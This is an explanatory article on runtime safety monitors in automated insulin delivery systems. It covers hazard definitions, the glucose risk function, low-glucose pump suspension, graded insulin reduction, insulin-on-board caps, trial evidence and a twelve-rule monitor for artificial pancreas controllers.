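# Runtime safety monitors that override learned controllers in closed-loop medical devices

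## How a safety monitor sits between controller and patient

A closed-loop medical device measures a patient, computes a treatment and delivers it without waiting for a person to approve each dose. People with type 1 diabetes wear one widely used example, the automated insulin delivery system, also called an artificial pancreas. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets tissue take up glucose from the blood, so patients must take insulin for life. Too little insulin leaves glucose high (hyperglycemia), which damages the eyes and other tissue over years, while too much makes glucose low (hypoglycemia), which can cause seizures, loss of consciousness or death within hours.

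A runtime safety monitor is a separate component that checks each command from the device's control program during use and can override it, meaning block or replace it. Monitors are of particular interest when the control program is a learned controller, such as a neural network, whose dosing behavior comes from data or from trial and error in simulation instead of from written rules. Learned controllers are still rare in insulin delivery. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven randomized trials of any kind of AI-assisted insulin dosing, several of which tested advice to doctors or patients instead of automatic delivery. Much of the evidence on monitors therefore comes from devices with conventional controllers.

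### One control cycle

Each cycle starts with a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a thin electrode under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between the cells. *Coming of age* (Thabit and Hovorka, 2016) gives an interval of one to five minutes between readings. The control program, which runs on a phone or in the pump, computes a rate of insulin delivery from the new reading and the record of earlier doses. The pump receives that rate as a command and pushes insulin through a small tube into the tissue under the skin. At one reading every five minutes, the loop runs 288 times a day.

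The record of earlier doses matters because insulin from an hour ago is still working. Insulin on board is the estimated amount of pump-delivered insulin that has yet to act. No sensor measures it, so the program calculates it from the delivery history and an assumed curve of how insulin wears off. Any error in that curve for a particular patient carries over into the estimate.

The monitor sits between the control program and the pump. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) build theirs as a wrapper, a layer of software that reads only the sensor readings going into the controller and the commands coming out. From these, the monitor derives glucose, insulin on board, and the rate at which each is changing. Suppose glucose is 105 mg/dL and falling, insulin on board is high and rising, and the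 controller commands the pump to deliver more insulin. That combination is dangerous however the controller arrived at the command, so the monitor can send the pump a rate of zero instead.

Where the monitor runs affects which errors it can catch. Many controllers are phone apps that send commands to the pump by radio, and a fault or an attacker can corrupt a command on the way. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later design from some of the same researchers, assumes a tamper-proof safety component in the last layer of computation, for example inside the pump. Some products now run the controller in the pump too. *Extended Use of the Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System in Adults* describes a wearable pump with the dosing algorithm built in.

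A major weakness of the monitor is that it uses the same sensor readings as the controller. Both designs assume that these readings are accurate or that another mechanism has already screened them. If a patient rolls onto the sensor while asleep and the pressure causes a falsely low reading, both the controller and the monitor receive it.

Thabit and Hovorka note that many conventional insulin-dosing algorithms already contain safety modules that cap insulin on board, limit the maximum rate, or suspend delivery when glucose is low or falling. In *Design of the Health Monitoring System for the Artificial Pancreas*, Harvey, Dassau and colleagues (2012) made the safety system a separate module that engages only as needed. This separation lets engineers change or replace the controller while keeping the safety module. When the controller is a reinforcement-learning policy, which learned its dosing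 strategy by trial and error, researchers usually call the monitor a shield.

### Why a learned controller is hard to check in advance

OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, computes doses from predefined equations, according to *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*. An engineer can trace a wrong dose to a term in one of those equations. This isn't possible with a neural network, because its behavior depends on a large set of fitted numbers. Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out that the outputs of such networks don't come with explanations and can change after slight disturbances of the input. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) lists safety among the problems that have hindered clinical use of controllers of this type.

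That leaves testing, which covers only the situations that arise in the test. Thabit and Hovorka report that a person's insulin needs can range from one-third to three times the planned amount, even without illness. Simulators reproduce part of this variation. In *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016) used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts. They found it of little help in tuning their controller because the agency had approved it for populations of patients, whereas they cared most about the extreme individuals in whom the controller failed.

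A small clinical trial can provide good evidence about a controller's average performance, but only weak evidence about rare commands. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes a trial in which 15 adults spent 20 hours on a neural-network controller and on the conventional algorithm it was meant to match. Time in range, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL, was 86 percent with the network and 87 percent without it. Fifteen people using a controller for 20 hours produce at most about 3,600 five-minute cycles. If a dangerous command occurred at random once in 10,000 cycles, the trial would have had a 70 percent chance of missing it, and a person wearing the device would experience one about every five weeks. Time in range can also obscure brief but serious harm, since 15 minutes of severe hypoglycemia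 take up only 1 percent of a day.

Comparing a network with the algorithm it imitates gives somewhat more assurance. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a miniature network tested in six adults. Of its small automatic doses, 99 percent differed from those of the original algorithm by less than 0.0317 units, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. A safety engineer would also want to know how far the remaining 1 percent differed.

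The argument for a monitor is that it has a narrower task than the controller. It only has to recognize doses that could lead to harm, whereas the controller has to find a good dose for every situation. A short list of conditions on glucose and insulin on board may be enough to recognize harmful doses. Zhou and colleagues assume that the monitor's logic is much simpler than the controller's, and so easier and cheaper to verify. This assumption is reasonable for a list of written rules, but much less so for a monitor that relies on its own neural network, as the one in *KnowSafe* does. Even a full verification of simple rules proves only that the software follows them. Whether the rules cover every dangerous situation is a medical question, and Zhou and colleagues concede that their monitor's performance depends heavily on how accurate and complete its rules are.

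### Why detection has to come early

Bequette and colleagues report that rapid-acting insulin delivered under the skin takes around 75 minutes to reach its peak effect, and Thabit and Hovorka give a total duration of three to five hours. Sensor readings are also delayed, because glucose in the tissue fluid lags glucose in the blood by roughly 5 to 10 minutes, according to Bequette and colleagues, and filtering the signal typically adds another 5 to 10. A reading can therefore reflect blood glucose from 20 minutes earlier, while the dose computed from it will act mostly over the next few hours.

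The pump can also push in only one direction. It can withhold insulin, but it cannot take back what it has delivered. Once there is too much insulin in the body, the usual remedy is to eat carbohydrates, which requires a patient who is awake and able to act. (Some experimental systems carry a second hormone, glucagon, that raises glucose.)

Stopping an insulin pump when glucose has already reached 70 mg/dL does little for the next hour, because insulin already delivered keeps acting. In a simplified example, a patient receives a steady background rate of 1 unit per hour, a typical figure in Bequette and colleagues, and each dose acts evenly over four hours. About 2 units are then on board at any moment. If the pump stops completely, the insulin effect is still three-quarters of its original level after one hour and half after two. Real insulin action follows a curve with a peak, but the delay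 remains. A single bad command can also do a lot of damage. Bequette and colleagues note that a large meal may call for 15 units within one five-minute interval. If the controller commanded that dose without a meal, this patient would receive 15 hours' worth of background insulin in five minutes.

### Regions of operation and unsafe control actions

To act before glucose is out of range, a monitor needs a definition of danger that covers the present command and its later effects. Zhou and colleagues supply one in their 2021 paper. They describe the patient at each cycle by a state, the set of measured and estimated quantities, and divide all possible states into three regions that do not overlap:

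- The hazardous region contains the states that can lead directly to harm.
- The safe region contains the desirable states.
- The possibly hazardous region contains states from which at least one available command leads back to safety. Without such a command, the patient will move into the hazardous region.

In *KnowSafe*'s example, glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL is hazardous, a target range such as 120 to 150 mg/dL is safe, and all other values are possibly hazardous.

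A command *u*, issued at time *t*, is then an unsafe control action if it takes the patient into the possibly hazardous region at the next step and the patient reaches the hazardous region between *t* and *t* + *T*. Here *T* is the period over which the command can affect the patient, which is measured in hours for rapid-acting insulin.

The definition does not limit the size of a dose. A large dose may be safe when glucose is high and little insulin is on board, and stopping delivery then may be unsafe because glucose will keep rising. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) lists overdosing and underdosing as the main hazards of these devices. A fixed ceiling on the pump rate protects only against overdosing, and only in part, because a moderate dose can be too much when plenty of insulin is already on board.

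### The risk function

Fixed limits at 70 and 180 mg/dL treat 69 and 40 as the same event, though 40 is far more dangerous. Researchers therefore also use a continuous score. Kovatchev (2018), in *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, dates the first elements of this risk analysis to 1997 and 1998 and says that it later became the base for safety systems in the artificial pancreas. With blood glucose (BG) in mg/dL and ln as the natural logarithm, the function is:

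risk(BG) = 10 × (1.509 × [(ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381])²

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 |
| 54 | 18.5 |
| 70 | 7.8 |
| 112.5 | about 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 |
| 250 | 22.4 |

For 180 mg/dL, ln BG is 5.193, and raising it to the power 1.084 gives 5.964. Subtracting 5.381 leaves 0.583, multiplying by 1.509 gives 0.879, and squaring and multiplying by 10 gives a risk of 7.7. The logarithm and the exponent stretch the low end of the scale, so 70 and 180 have almost equal risks although 70 is much closer to the zero point. Readings of 54 and 171 are both 58.5 mg/dL from the zero point, but the risk is 18.5 at 54 and only 6.1 at 171. This asymmetry is clinically appropriate because low glucose is the greater short-term threat.

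Zhou and colleagues label simulated data by averaging the risk function over a window of readings, such as an hour, separately for low and high glucose. The expression that the function squares is negative below 112.5 mg/dL, which distinguishes low readings from high ones. A window counts as hazardous if its risk index is still rising and exceeds 5 on the low side or 9 on the high side. Single readings of about 77 and 187 mg/dL carry those risks, so the low label can apply slightly before glucose falls to the conventional limit of 70, and the high label slightly after it rises past 180. The labels also differ from the regions in *KnowSafe*, where 112.5 mg/dL, the point of zero risk, falls outside the example target band. A monitor's score therefore depends partly on how its designers define a hazard.

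### False alarms, missed hazards and reaction time

A useful alert comes before the hazard, so comparing alerts with hazards reading by reading would penalize a monitor for being early. Zhou and colleagues instead count an alert as correct if a hazard follows within a tolerance window. If no hazard follows within the window, the alert is a false alarm. A hazard with no alert in the window before it counts as missed.

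The false positive rate is the share of hazard-free samples that trigger an alert, and the false negative rate is the share of hazardous cases that the monitor misses. Accuracy can mislead when hazards are uncommon. If 5 percent of samples are hazardous, a monitor that never raises an alert is 95 percent accurate. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct alerts, FP false alarms and FN missed hazards. The score is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that never raises an alert.

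Even a low false positive rate can cause frequent interruptions. At 288 cycles a day, a rate of 1 percent means nearly three false alerts a day, though they may cluster. Zhou and colleagues also score each simulated run as a whole, and by that measure one false alert can count against an otherwise quiet run.

Reaction time, the interval between an alert and when the hazard would begin, limits how long a correction has to work. In the simulations of Zhou and colleagues, hazards began an average of about three hours after the controller fault started. An alert one hour into such a fault leaves two hours, enough for stopping delivery to have a substantial effect. If the alert comes ten minutes before the hazard, a pump alone can do almost nothing. Designers can gain reaction time by making the monitor more sensitive, but earlier alerts rest on less evidence, so more of them will be false.

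A false alarm from a monitor that overrides the controller changes the patient's treatment, rather than just disturbing their sleep, trying their patience and perhaps weakening their trust in the next alarm. If the monitor wrongly predicts low glucose, it withholds insulin that the patient needs, and glucose rises. Wrongly predicting high glucose is worse, because the correction is extra insulin, which the pump cannot remove once the error is discovered. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by pairing four monitors with the same corrective rule. Depending on the monitor, overrides after false alarms created between 8 and 227 new hazards in simulated patients who would otherwise have stayed out of danger.

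## Insulin pumps that stop delivery when glucose is low or falling

In 2009, Medtronic began selling an insulin pump outside the United States that could automatically stop its own delivery. The older pumps in this section override a fixed schedule of background (basal) insulin, and the newer ones work alongside conventional dosing algorithms, so none of them overrides a learned controller. They are still relevant because researchers have tested them for months on people living at home.

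*Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* (Vettoretti and Facchinetti, 2019) describes most of these overrides with an attenuation factor φ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the pump multiplies the programmed basal rate. In a suspension, φ is either 1 (normal delivery) or 0 (no delivery), while graded methods also use the values in between.

### Suspension at a threshold

Medtronic's 2009 pump, the Paradigm Veo, stops basal delivery when the sensor reading falls below a limit that the user sets between 40 and 110 mg/dL. If the user does nothing, the pump delivers no insulin for two hours, then resumes normal delivery for four hours whatever the sensor reads. The MiniMed 530G, which reached the US market in 2013, follows the same six-hour cycle with a limit between 60 and 90 mg/dL. On both pumps, the user can restart delivery at any time.

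The four hours of forced delivery protect against diabetic ketoacidosis. When insulin is scarce, the body burns fat and produces acids called ketones, which reach life-threatening levels in ketoacidosis. But the forced delivery also means that a patient whose glucose is still low after two hours gets insulin anyway.

In data that Veo users uploaded in 2010, the most common glucose limit for suspending delivery was between 50 and 60 mg/dL. Users of the 530G later set an average limit of 62.8 mg/dL. A low limit spares the user some interruptions, but the pump then acts only when glucose is already well below 70 mg/dL. About half of all suspensions lasted five minutes or less, and only a tenth ran for the full two hours. Vettoretti and Facchinetti conclude that two hours may be too long for most events.

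### Suspension on a predicted low

Predictive suspension stops delivery earlier, when the projected glucose value is too low. The pump makes this projection by extending the recent trend of the sensor readings, usually by 30 minutes. Medtronic's MiniMed 640G, on sale outside the United States from 2015, works this way, as does Basal-IQ, a feature of Tandem's t:slim X2 pump. According to *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, Basal-IQ uses simple linear regression, which fits a straight line to the readings.

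| Pump | Stops basal delivery when | Resumes when | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm Veo | Glucose is below a limit of 40–110 mg/dL | Two hours have passed | 2 hours, then 4 hours of delivery |
| MiniMed 640G, with a limit T of 50–90 mg/dL | Glucose is below T + 70 and the 30-minute projection is below T + 20 | Glucose is at least T + 20, the projection is at least T + 40, and 30 minutes have passed | 2 hours, then 4 hours of delivery |
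| t:slim X2 with Basal-IQ | The 30-minute projection is below 80 mg/dL, or glucose is below 70 | Glucose begins to rise, after at least 5 minutes | 2 hours |

With the low-glucose threshold T set at 60 mg/dL, the 640G resumes delivery only when glucose is at least 80 mg/dL and predicted to reach at least 100. Basal-IQ can resume as soon as glucose starts to rise. Resuming sooner means the patient misses less insulin, which limits the later rise in glucose, but the patient may still be low when delivery restarts. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* lists insulin on board among the inputs to the glucose predictions, whereas Vettoretti and Facchinetti state that the commercial algorithms available in 2019 used only sensor readings.

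Suppose glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. At that rate it would reach 50 mg/dL in 30 minutes, so both predictive pumps stop delivery, while a pump with a fixed limit of 70 mg/dL keeps delivering insulin for another 20 minutes. At a basal rate of 1 unit per hour, a 45-minute suspension withholds 0.75 units. If one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, glucose will eventually be about 37 mg/dL higher than it would have been without the suspension.

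That effect takes hours to develop. If each dose acts evenly over four hours, as assumed earlier, the suspension raises glucose by less than 2 mg/dL after 30 minutes and by about 15 mg/dL after two hours. If glucose kept falling at 2 mg/dL a minute, the patient would reach 52 mg/dL instead of 50 and would need to eat.

Suspension is much better suited to a small excess of basal insulin than to a mistaken mealtime dose. If glucose is 85 mg/dL and falling by 0.2 mg/dL a minute, as it might overnight when the basal rate is slightly too high, Basal-IQ projects 79 and stops delivery. On the same assumptions, glucose levels off at about 79 after an hour. Without the suspension, it would fall to 70 after 75 minutes.

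Bruce Buckingham's research group found a trade-off between early alerts and false ones when it tested predictive suspension in patients' homes, as Vettoretti and Facchinetti recount. With a 70-minute projection, hypoglycemia occurred on 19 percent of nights, against 26 percent of control nights, but mean morning glucose rose from 125 to 158 mg/dL. The group then cut the projection to 30 minutes, barred suspensions when glucose was above 230 mg/dL, and restarted delivery as soon as glucose rose. With these changes, hypoglycemia occurred on 16 percent of nights, against 30 percent of control nights, and mean morning glucose was 144 mg/dL, against 133. Because the group changed several rules at once, the improvement cannot be attributed to the shorter projection alone.

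### Suspension inside a closed loop

In a closed loop, the algorithm can raise the basal rate as well as lower it, and suspending delivery becomes one of its safety rules. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* (Bally, Thabit and colleagues, 2017) and *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility* (Musolino, Allen and colleagues, 2019) are trial protocols that describe such rules for FlorenceM, a University of Cambridge system with a conventional controller. A phone computes a new basal rate every 10 minutes from a mathematical model of the patient's glucose. The safety rules cap the rate and stop delivery when sensor glucose is at or below 4.3 mmol/L (77 mg/dL) or is falling rapidly.

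The fallback depends on which part has failed. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump returns to its preset basal rate within 30 minutes. Bally and colleagues chose this rate to limit the risk of delivering either too much or too little insulin. Stopping delivery would protect against low glucose but leave the patient without insulin until the signal returned.

If the phone goes out of range while the sensor still works, the pump again returns to the preset rate, but it can still suspend delivery without the phone when glucose reaches a low threshold. Musolino and colleagues initially set this threshold at 70 mg/dL and left predictive suspension off. In earlier closed-loop systems, a broken link left the patient on the preset rate with no automatic stop.

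Closed-loop systems reduce low-glucose episodes. *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* compares 1,680 days of closed-loop delivery with 1,680 days of pump therapy in adults. There were 377 low-glucose episodes with the closed loop and 662 without it, and the nighttime count fell from 205 to 87. Because the controller was adjusting insulin throughout, it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the safety rules.

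The t:slim X2 with Control-IQ, a closed-loop algorithm in use in 2026, shows the same integration. It is covered in that year's joint guidelines from the German and Austrian diabetes societies, *Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems, physical activity and sports*. Like Basal-IQ, it predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, but it can raise or lower delivery and add a correction dose once an hour. It calculates insulin on board from all mealtime and correction doses and all departures from the programmed basal rate, using a fixed action time of five hours. The exact cutoffs of the older pumps don't reliably predict how newer systems behave, because a closed loop can cut the rate well before any suspension rule would apply.

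### Graded reduction

A suspension rule makes no distinction between a projected 79 and a projected 50. At the University of Virginia, Boris Kovatchev's group designed an algorithm called Brakes that reduces the basal rate as the risk of hypoglycemia rises. It averages the sensor readings over 15 minutes and acts when the average is below 120 mg/dL and falling. The attenuation factor is then:

φ = 1 / (1 + Γ × R)

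Here R is the glucose risk function from the previous section, and Γ is a setting for each patient, derived from total daily insulin and from how far one unit lowers that patient's glucose. Delivery returns to normal as soon as the average starts to rise. With Γ set to 1 for illustration, the formula gives these rates:

| Average glucose (mg/dL) | Risk | Share of basal rate delivered |
|---|---|---|
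| 100 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 90 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 80 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 70 | 7.8 | 11% |

The insulin rate drops from two-thirds of normal at 100 mg/dL to one-fifth at 80 mg/dL. Glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute crosses that range in 10 minutes. Vettoretti and Facchinetti similarly object that the curve is so steep that its effect may differ little from that of an on-off switch.

A second version, Power Brakes, uses the sensor readings and the insulin delivered to predict glucose 15 minutes ahead, and puts the predicted value into the formula. The group tested both versions on simulated patients. When the basal rate was too high, 59 percent of the patients became hypoglycemic without an override, compared with 26 percent with Brakes and 7 percent with Power Brakes. When a patient took a mealtime dose and then skipped the meal, Brakes shortened the lows but prevented none, while Power Brakes prevented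 32 of 90. Nearly all the lows disappeared once the software also advised patients to eat 15 grams of carbohydrate whenever predicted glucose fell below 80.

A later variant, built as the safety module of a closed-loop system, lowers its glucose prediction to account for insulin on board. In a simulated day with a faulty basal rate, it eliminated hypoglycemia but raised glucose levels. As of 2019, Vettoretti and Facchinetti knew of no clinical trial of either Brakes algorithm on its own. Patients had used them only inside closed-loop systems, where nobody could separate their effect from the controller's.

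### Caps on insulin on board

Suspension and graded reduction respond to low or falling glucose. A cap on insulin on board can act while glucose is still high, because it limits how much unused insulin may build up in the body. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) describes such a cap around a conventional controller. The software estimates insulin on board with a model in which insulin passes through two compartments on its way into the blood. While the estimate is above the cap, the software raises the controller's glucose target, so the controller computes a smaller dose. The target returns to normal once the estimate falls below the cap.

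Between meals, the cap is *K* × 2*u*/*k*, where *u* is the programmed basal rate and *k* is the rate at which insulin leaves each compartment. Steady basal delivery leaves *u*/*k* in each of the two compartments, so 2*u*/*k* is the usual amount of insulin on board. *K* sets how far above that amount the controller may raise it. Bertachi and colleagues use 1.3 by day and 1.1 at night. For a patient who normally has 2 units on board, the cap is 2.6 units by day and 2.2 at night.

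A mealtime dose immediately pushes the estimate of insulin on board over the cap, and the software holds further delivery at zero until the estimate comes down. This could leave a patient's glucose high if the meal needed more insulin than the dose supplied. The software therefore checks glucose after a delay of 1.5 minutes per gram of carbohydrate, or about 68 minutes for a 45-gram meal. If glucose is still above a chosen level, the software raises the cap to the current estimate so the controller can add more insulin.

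The cap is hard to set because a high one rarely takes effect and a low one blocks insulin the patient needs. In an earlier trial, 20 patients ate a single 60-gram meal with a fixed cap calculated for that meal. They spent less time in hyperglycemia than on ordinary pump therapy, without a higher risk of hypoglycemia. Bertachi and colleagues have tested the adjustable cap only in simulation, where it reduced time in hypoglycemia. In their design, the cap does not block the dose for an announced meal, because that dose goes to the pump as a separate term. If the patient then fails to eat, the software can withhold only later insulin.

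### The randomized trials

*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a 2023 systematic review, found 11 studies of threshold and predictive suspension, 10 of them randomized trials. The trials had 1,130 participants in total, and observation lasted from two weeks to 12 months. Device manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave in-kind support to three more.

The largest trial, ASPIRE In-Home, tested threshold suspension (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013, *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*). It enrolled people aged 16 to 70 who had had at least two nighttime lows during a two-week run-in period. The researchers randomly assigned 121 patients to a Veo pump with suspension, initially set at 70 mg/dL, and 126 to a pump without it. Both groups wore their pumps with a sensor for three months. Patients in the suspension group had to keep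 the feature on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

| Outcome | With suspension | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Nighttime lows per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of a nighttime low (mg/dL × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Nighttime readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Change in glycated hemoglobin (percentage points) | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Severe hypoglycemic events | 0 | 4 |
| Cases of ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

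Lows, measured by depth and duration combined, were 37.5 percent smaller with suspension. Glycated hemoglobin, a blood measure of average glucose over the preceding months, barely changed in either group, so suspension reduced lows without measurably raising average glucose.

The severe events are weaker evidence. If suspension had no effect, there would be about a 7 percent chance of all four occurring in the control group. In one of the four, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a limit of 70 mg/dL would not have stopped the pump. The trial also excluded low-glucose episodes during which the patient had recently used the pump, and it relied entirely on sensor readings. Medtronic sponsored the trial and employed three of the authors.

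Another trial lasted six months and enrolled people who could no longer feel hypoglycemia coming on. Vettoretti and Facchinetti report that the rate of moderate and severe events fell from 129.6 to 28.4 per 100 patient-months with threshold suspension. The comparison group used a pump without a sensor, so some of the benefit may have come from the sensor and its alarms.

The same review describes a 42-night trial of predictive suspension, which tested the 30-minute algorithm from Buckingham's group in 127 participants aged 4 and over. Among adults and older adolescents, the median size of the lows fell by 81 percent, and the share of nights with a reading below 60 mg/dL fell from 33 to 21 percent. In the younger age groups, median time below 70 mg/dL fell by about half.

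A randomized trial of the 640G in children and adolescents found fewer lows under 65 mg/dL but no significant change in lows under 50. This fits the arithmetic above, since stopping basal insulin does little against a steep fall. In an uncontrolled study of the same pump, glucose stayed above the user's limit in 83 percent of predictive suspensions. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how many of those predicted lows would have happened without the suspensions.

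### Rebound and ketones after a suspension

When a pump withholds insulin during a low, the patient is still short of that insulin hours later, after the low is over. In ASPIRE In-Home, 1,438 nighttime suspensions with usable data lasted the full two hours. When they ended, glucose averaged 93 mg/dL, and a third of the patients' readings were still below 70. Two hours after delivery resumed, the average was 169 mg/dL, and 26 percent of readings were above 200.

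A two-hour stop at 1 unit per hour withholds 2 units of insulin, which would eventually add 100 mg/dL for the patient in the earlier example. The average rise in the trial, from around 70 to 169 mg/dL, was close to that, although Bergenstal and colleagues did not know whether patients had eaten. Comparing with the control group is a fairer way to measure the effect of suspension, because glucose rebounded in both groups. Four hours after the start of a nighttime low, average glucose was 162 mg/dL with suspension and 140 without it, so suspension added about 22 mg/dL.

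Bergenstal and colleagues conclude that the suspensions did not result in hyperglycemia. This is true of the averages, but a quarter of readings were above 200 mg/dL. In the 42-night trial, high morning glucose was also more common after nights with predictive suspension. Among 11- to 14-year-olds, morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL after 42 percent of nights with predictive suspension, compared with 32 percent of nights without it. For older participants, the figures were 27 and 21 percent. In the 640G trial, children with predictive suspension spent more time above 140 mg/dL but not above 180.

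Repeated suspensions can do more harm, especially when a false low reading triggers them. In another study of threshold suspension, a subset of 24 patients had 14 nights with more than one two-hour suspension. The average morning reading after those nights was 112 mg/dL on the sensor but 239 mg/dL on a fingerstick meter. The investigators attributed the gap to sensor calibration errors.

Ketones have been less of a problem than high glucose. Patients in ASPIRE In-Home tested their urine every morning and found no ketones 94.8 percent of the time with suspension and 96.2 percent without it. Large amounts appeared in 0.2 percent of tests in both groups. Patients also had to test their blood for ketones when a meter reading exceeded 300 mg/dL or when they had symptoms. The suspension group recorded 340 of these tests and the control group 242, so very high glucose may have been somewhat more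 common with suspension. Ketones were above 0.6 mmol/L, the trial's cutoff for a raised level, in 8.8 percent of the suspension group's blood tests and 7.0 percent of the control group's. The 42-night trial found no significant increase in morning blood ketones.

### When the infusion set has failed

These reassuring ketone results come mostly from patients who had a normal amount of insulin under the skin when the pump stopped. In the simplified four-hour model, half of the insulin effect remains at the end of a two-hour suspension. A patient starts the suspension with much less insulin if the infusion set (the tube and cannula that carry insulin into the tissue) has begun to leak or block. Bequette and colleagues note that pumps can monitor the pressure in the line, but many faults do not set off the pressure alarm.

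If an infusion set delivers only half of the intended insulin, a suspension stops that half too. If the set delivers nothing, suspending the pump has no physical effect but can hide the fault. Glucose often rises after a suspension, so the patient may mistake the effect of a failed set for an ordinary rebound and wait for it to pass. The rule that forces four hours of delivery doesn't help in this case, because the pump runs but no insulin reaches the patient.

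A patient whose infusion set fails just as a two-hour suspension ends has already used up half of the insulin reserve. In the four-hour model, the insulin effect ends two hours after the failure, compared with four hours if the set had failed during normal delivery.

Overrides based on insulin on board are also unreliable when an infusion set fails. The estimate is based on what the pump tried to deliver, so it will be too high. A cap would then restrict insulin because of doses that never reached the patient, just as ketones were rising. A meter glucose check and a ketone test would reveal the problem, and the remedy is a new infusion set at a new site.

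The trials were too small to show how often suspension makes an infusion set failure worse. In ASPIRE In-Home, Bergenstal and colleagues attributed three episodes of glucose above 300 mg/dL with raised ketones to set failure in the suspension group, and none in the control group. Two similar events occurred during the run-in weeks, when no patient's pump had the suspension feature.

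## A rule-based monitor with thresholds learned for each patient

Suspension rules depend mainly on glucose, and caps depend on insulin on board. The monitor that Zhou and colleagues presented at a dependable-computing conference in 2021 combines glucose and insulin on board with the controller's latest command, so it can catch too little insulin as well as too much.

Ahmed's 2019 master's thesis at the University of Virginia, *Synthesis of a Context-Aware Safety Monitor for an Artificial Pancreas System*, presented an early version with rules derived from a hazard analysis and refined in simulation. That monitor raised 175 false alarms, against 649 for a comparison monitor, but its alerts left 33 fewer minutes to react. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues followed the 2021 paper with a longer journal version that included more tests, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors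 for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Zhou's 2024 dissertation, *Context-Aware Assurance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the rule framework as the foundation of the group's later work on correcting hazards.

The tests ran the monitor with two conventional controllers, OpenAPS and a basal-bolus program. The monitor needs only the glucose readings and the controller's commands, so engineers could also attach it to a learned controller, but the tests did not include one.

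### From hazard analysis to twelve rules

The rules come from systems-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers start from the accidents they want to prevent and work back to the commands that could cause them. Here the accidents are the complications of low and high glucose, and the hazards that lead to them are too much insulin (H1) and too little (H2).

The engineers then choose the quantities that describe the patient's situation: glucose, insulin on board, and the rate at which each is changing. They also sort the controller's commands into four types, depending on whether they decrease, increase, stop or leave the insulin rate unchanged. Glucose can be above or below target, and glucose and insulin on board can each be rising, steady or falling. With the four command types, that makes 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations, and dividing insulin on board into high and low would add more.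 Software can list the combinations, but people have to choose the hazards and the quantities.

Zhou and colleagues ended up with twelve rules. Each has its own threshold, written β.

| Rules | Glucose | Insulin on board | Unsafe command | Predicted hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Above target, rising | Falling or steady, below β | Decrease | High glucose |
| 3–5 | Above target, falling | Rising, falling or steady, below β | Decrease | High glucose |
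| 6–8 | Below target, falling | Rising, falling or steady, above β | Increase | Low glucose |
| 9 | Above target | Below β | Stop | High glucose |
| 10 | Below β | Any | Anything except stop | Low glucose |
| 11 | Above target, rising | Steady or falling, below β | Keep | High glucose |
| 12 | Below target, falling | Steady or rising, above β | Keep | Low glucose |

The list has at least one gap, because no rule covers an increase in insulin while glucose is above target, however much insulin is already on board. If glucose is 150 mg/dL and a faulty controller raises the rate to several times the normal level, no rule applies until glucose falls below target, and by then much of the excess insulin is already in the body. A rule against such increases would need a well-chosen threshold, because more insulin is often the right response to high glucose.

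### One rule in numbers

Zhou and colleagues write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities and time. Rule 6 is:

G[t0, te] ((BG < BGT ∧ BG′ < 0) ∧ (IOB′ > 0 ∧ IOB > β6) ∧ u2 ⇒ F[0, T] H1)

BG is glucose, BGT is the target, and IOB is insulin on board. A prime marks a rate of change, so BG′ < 0 means glucose is falling. The symbol ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies", and u2 is the command to increase insulin. G, for "globally", means the rule holds from the start of operation, t0, to the end, te. F, for "eventually", means the hazard occurs within the next *T* minutes or hours.

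*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) uses the same "eventually" operator for drug treatment. After a patient takes a pill, the expected effect must appear between an earliest and a latest time.

When a command arrives, the monitor checks the conditions before the arrow in the rule and treats a match as a prediction of the hazard. It cannot check the part after the arrow at that point because that part concerns the future.

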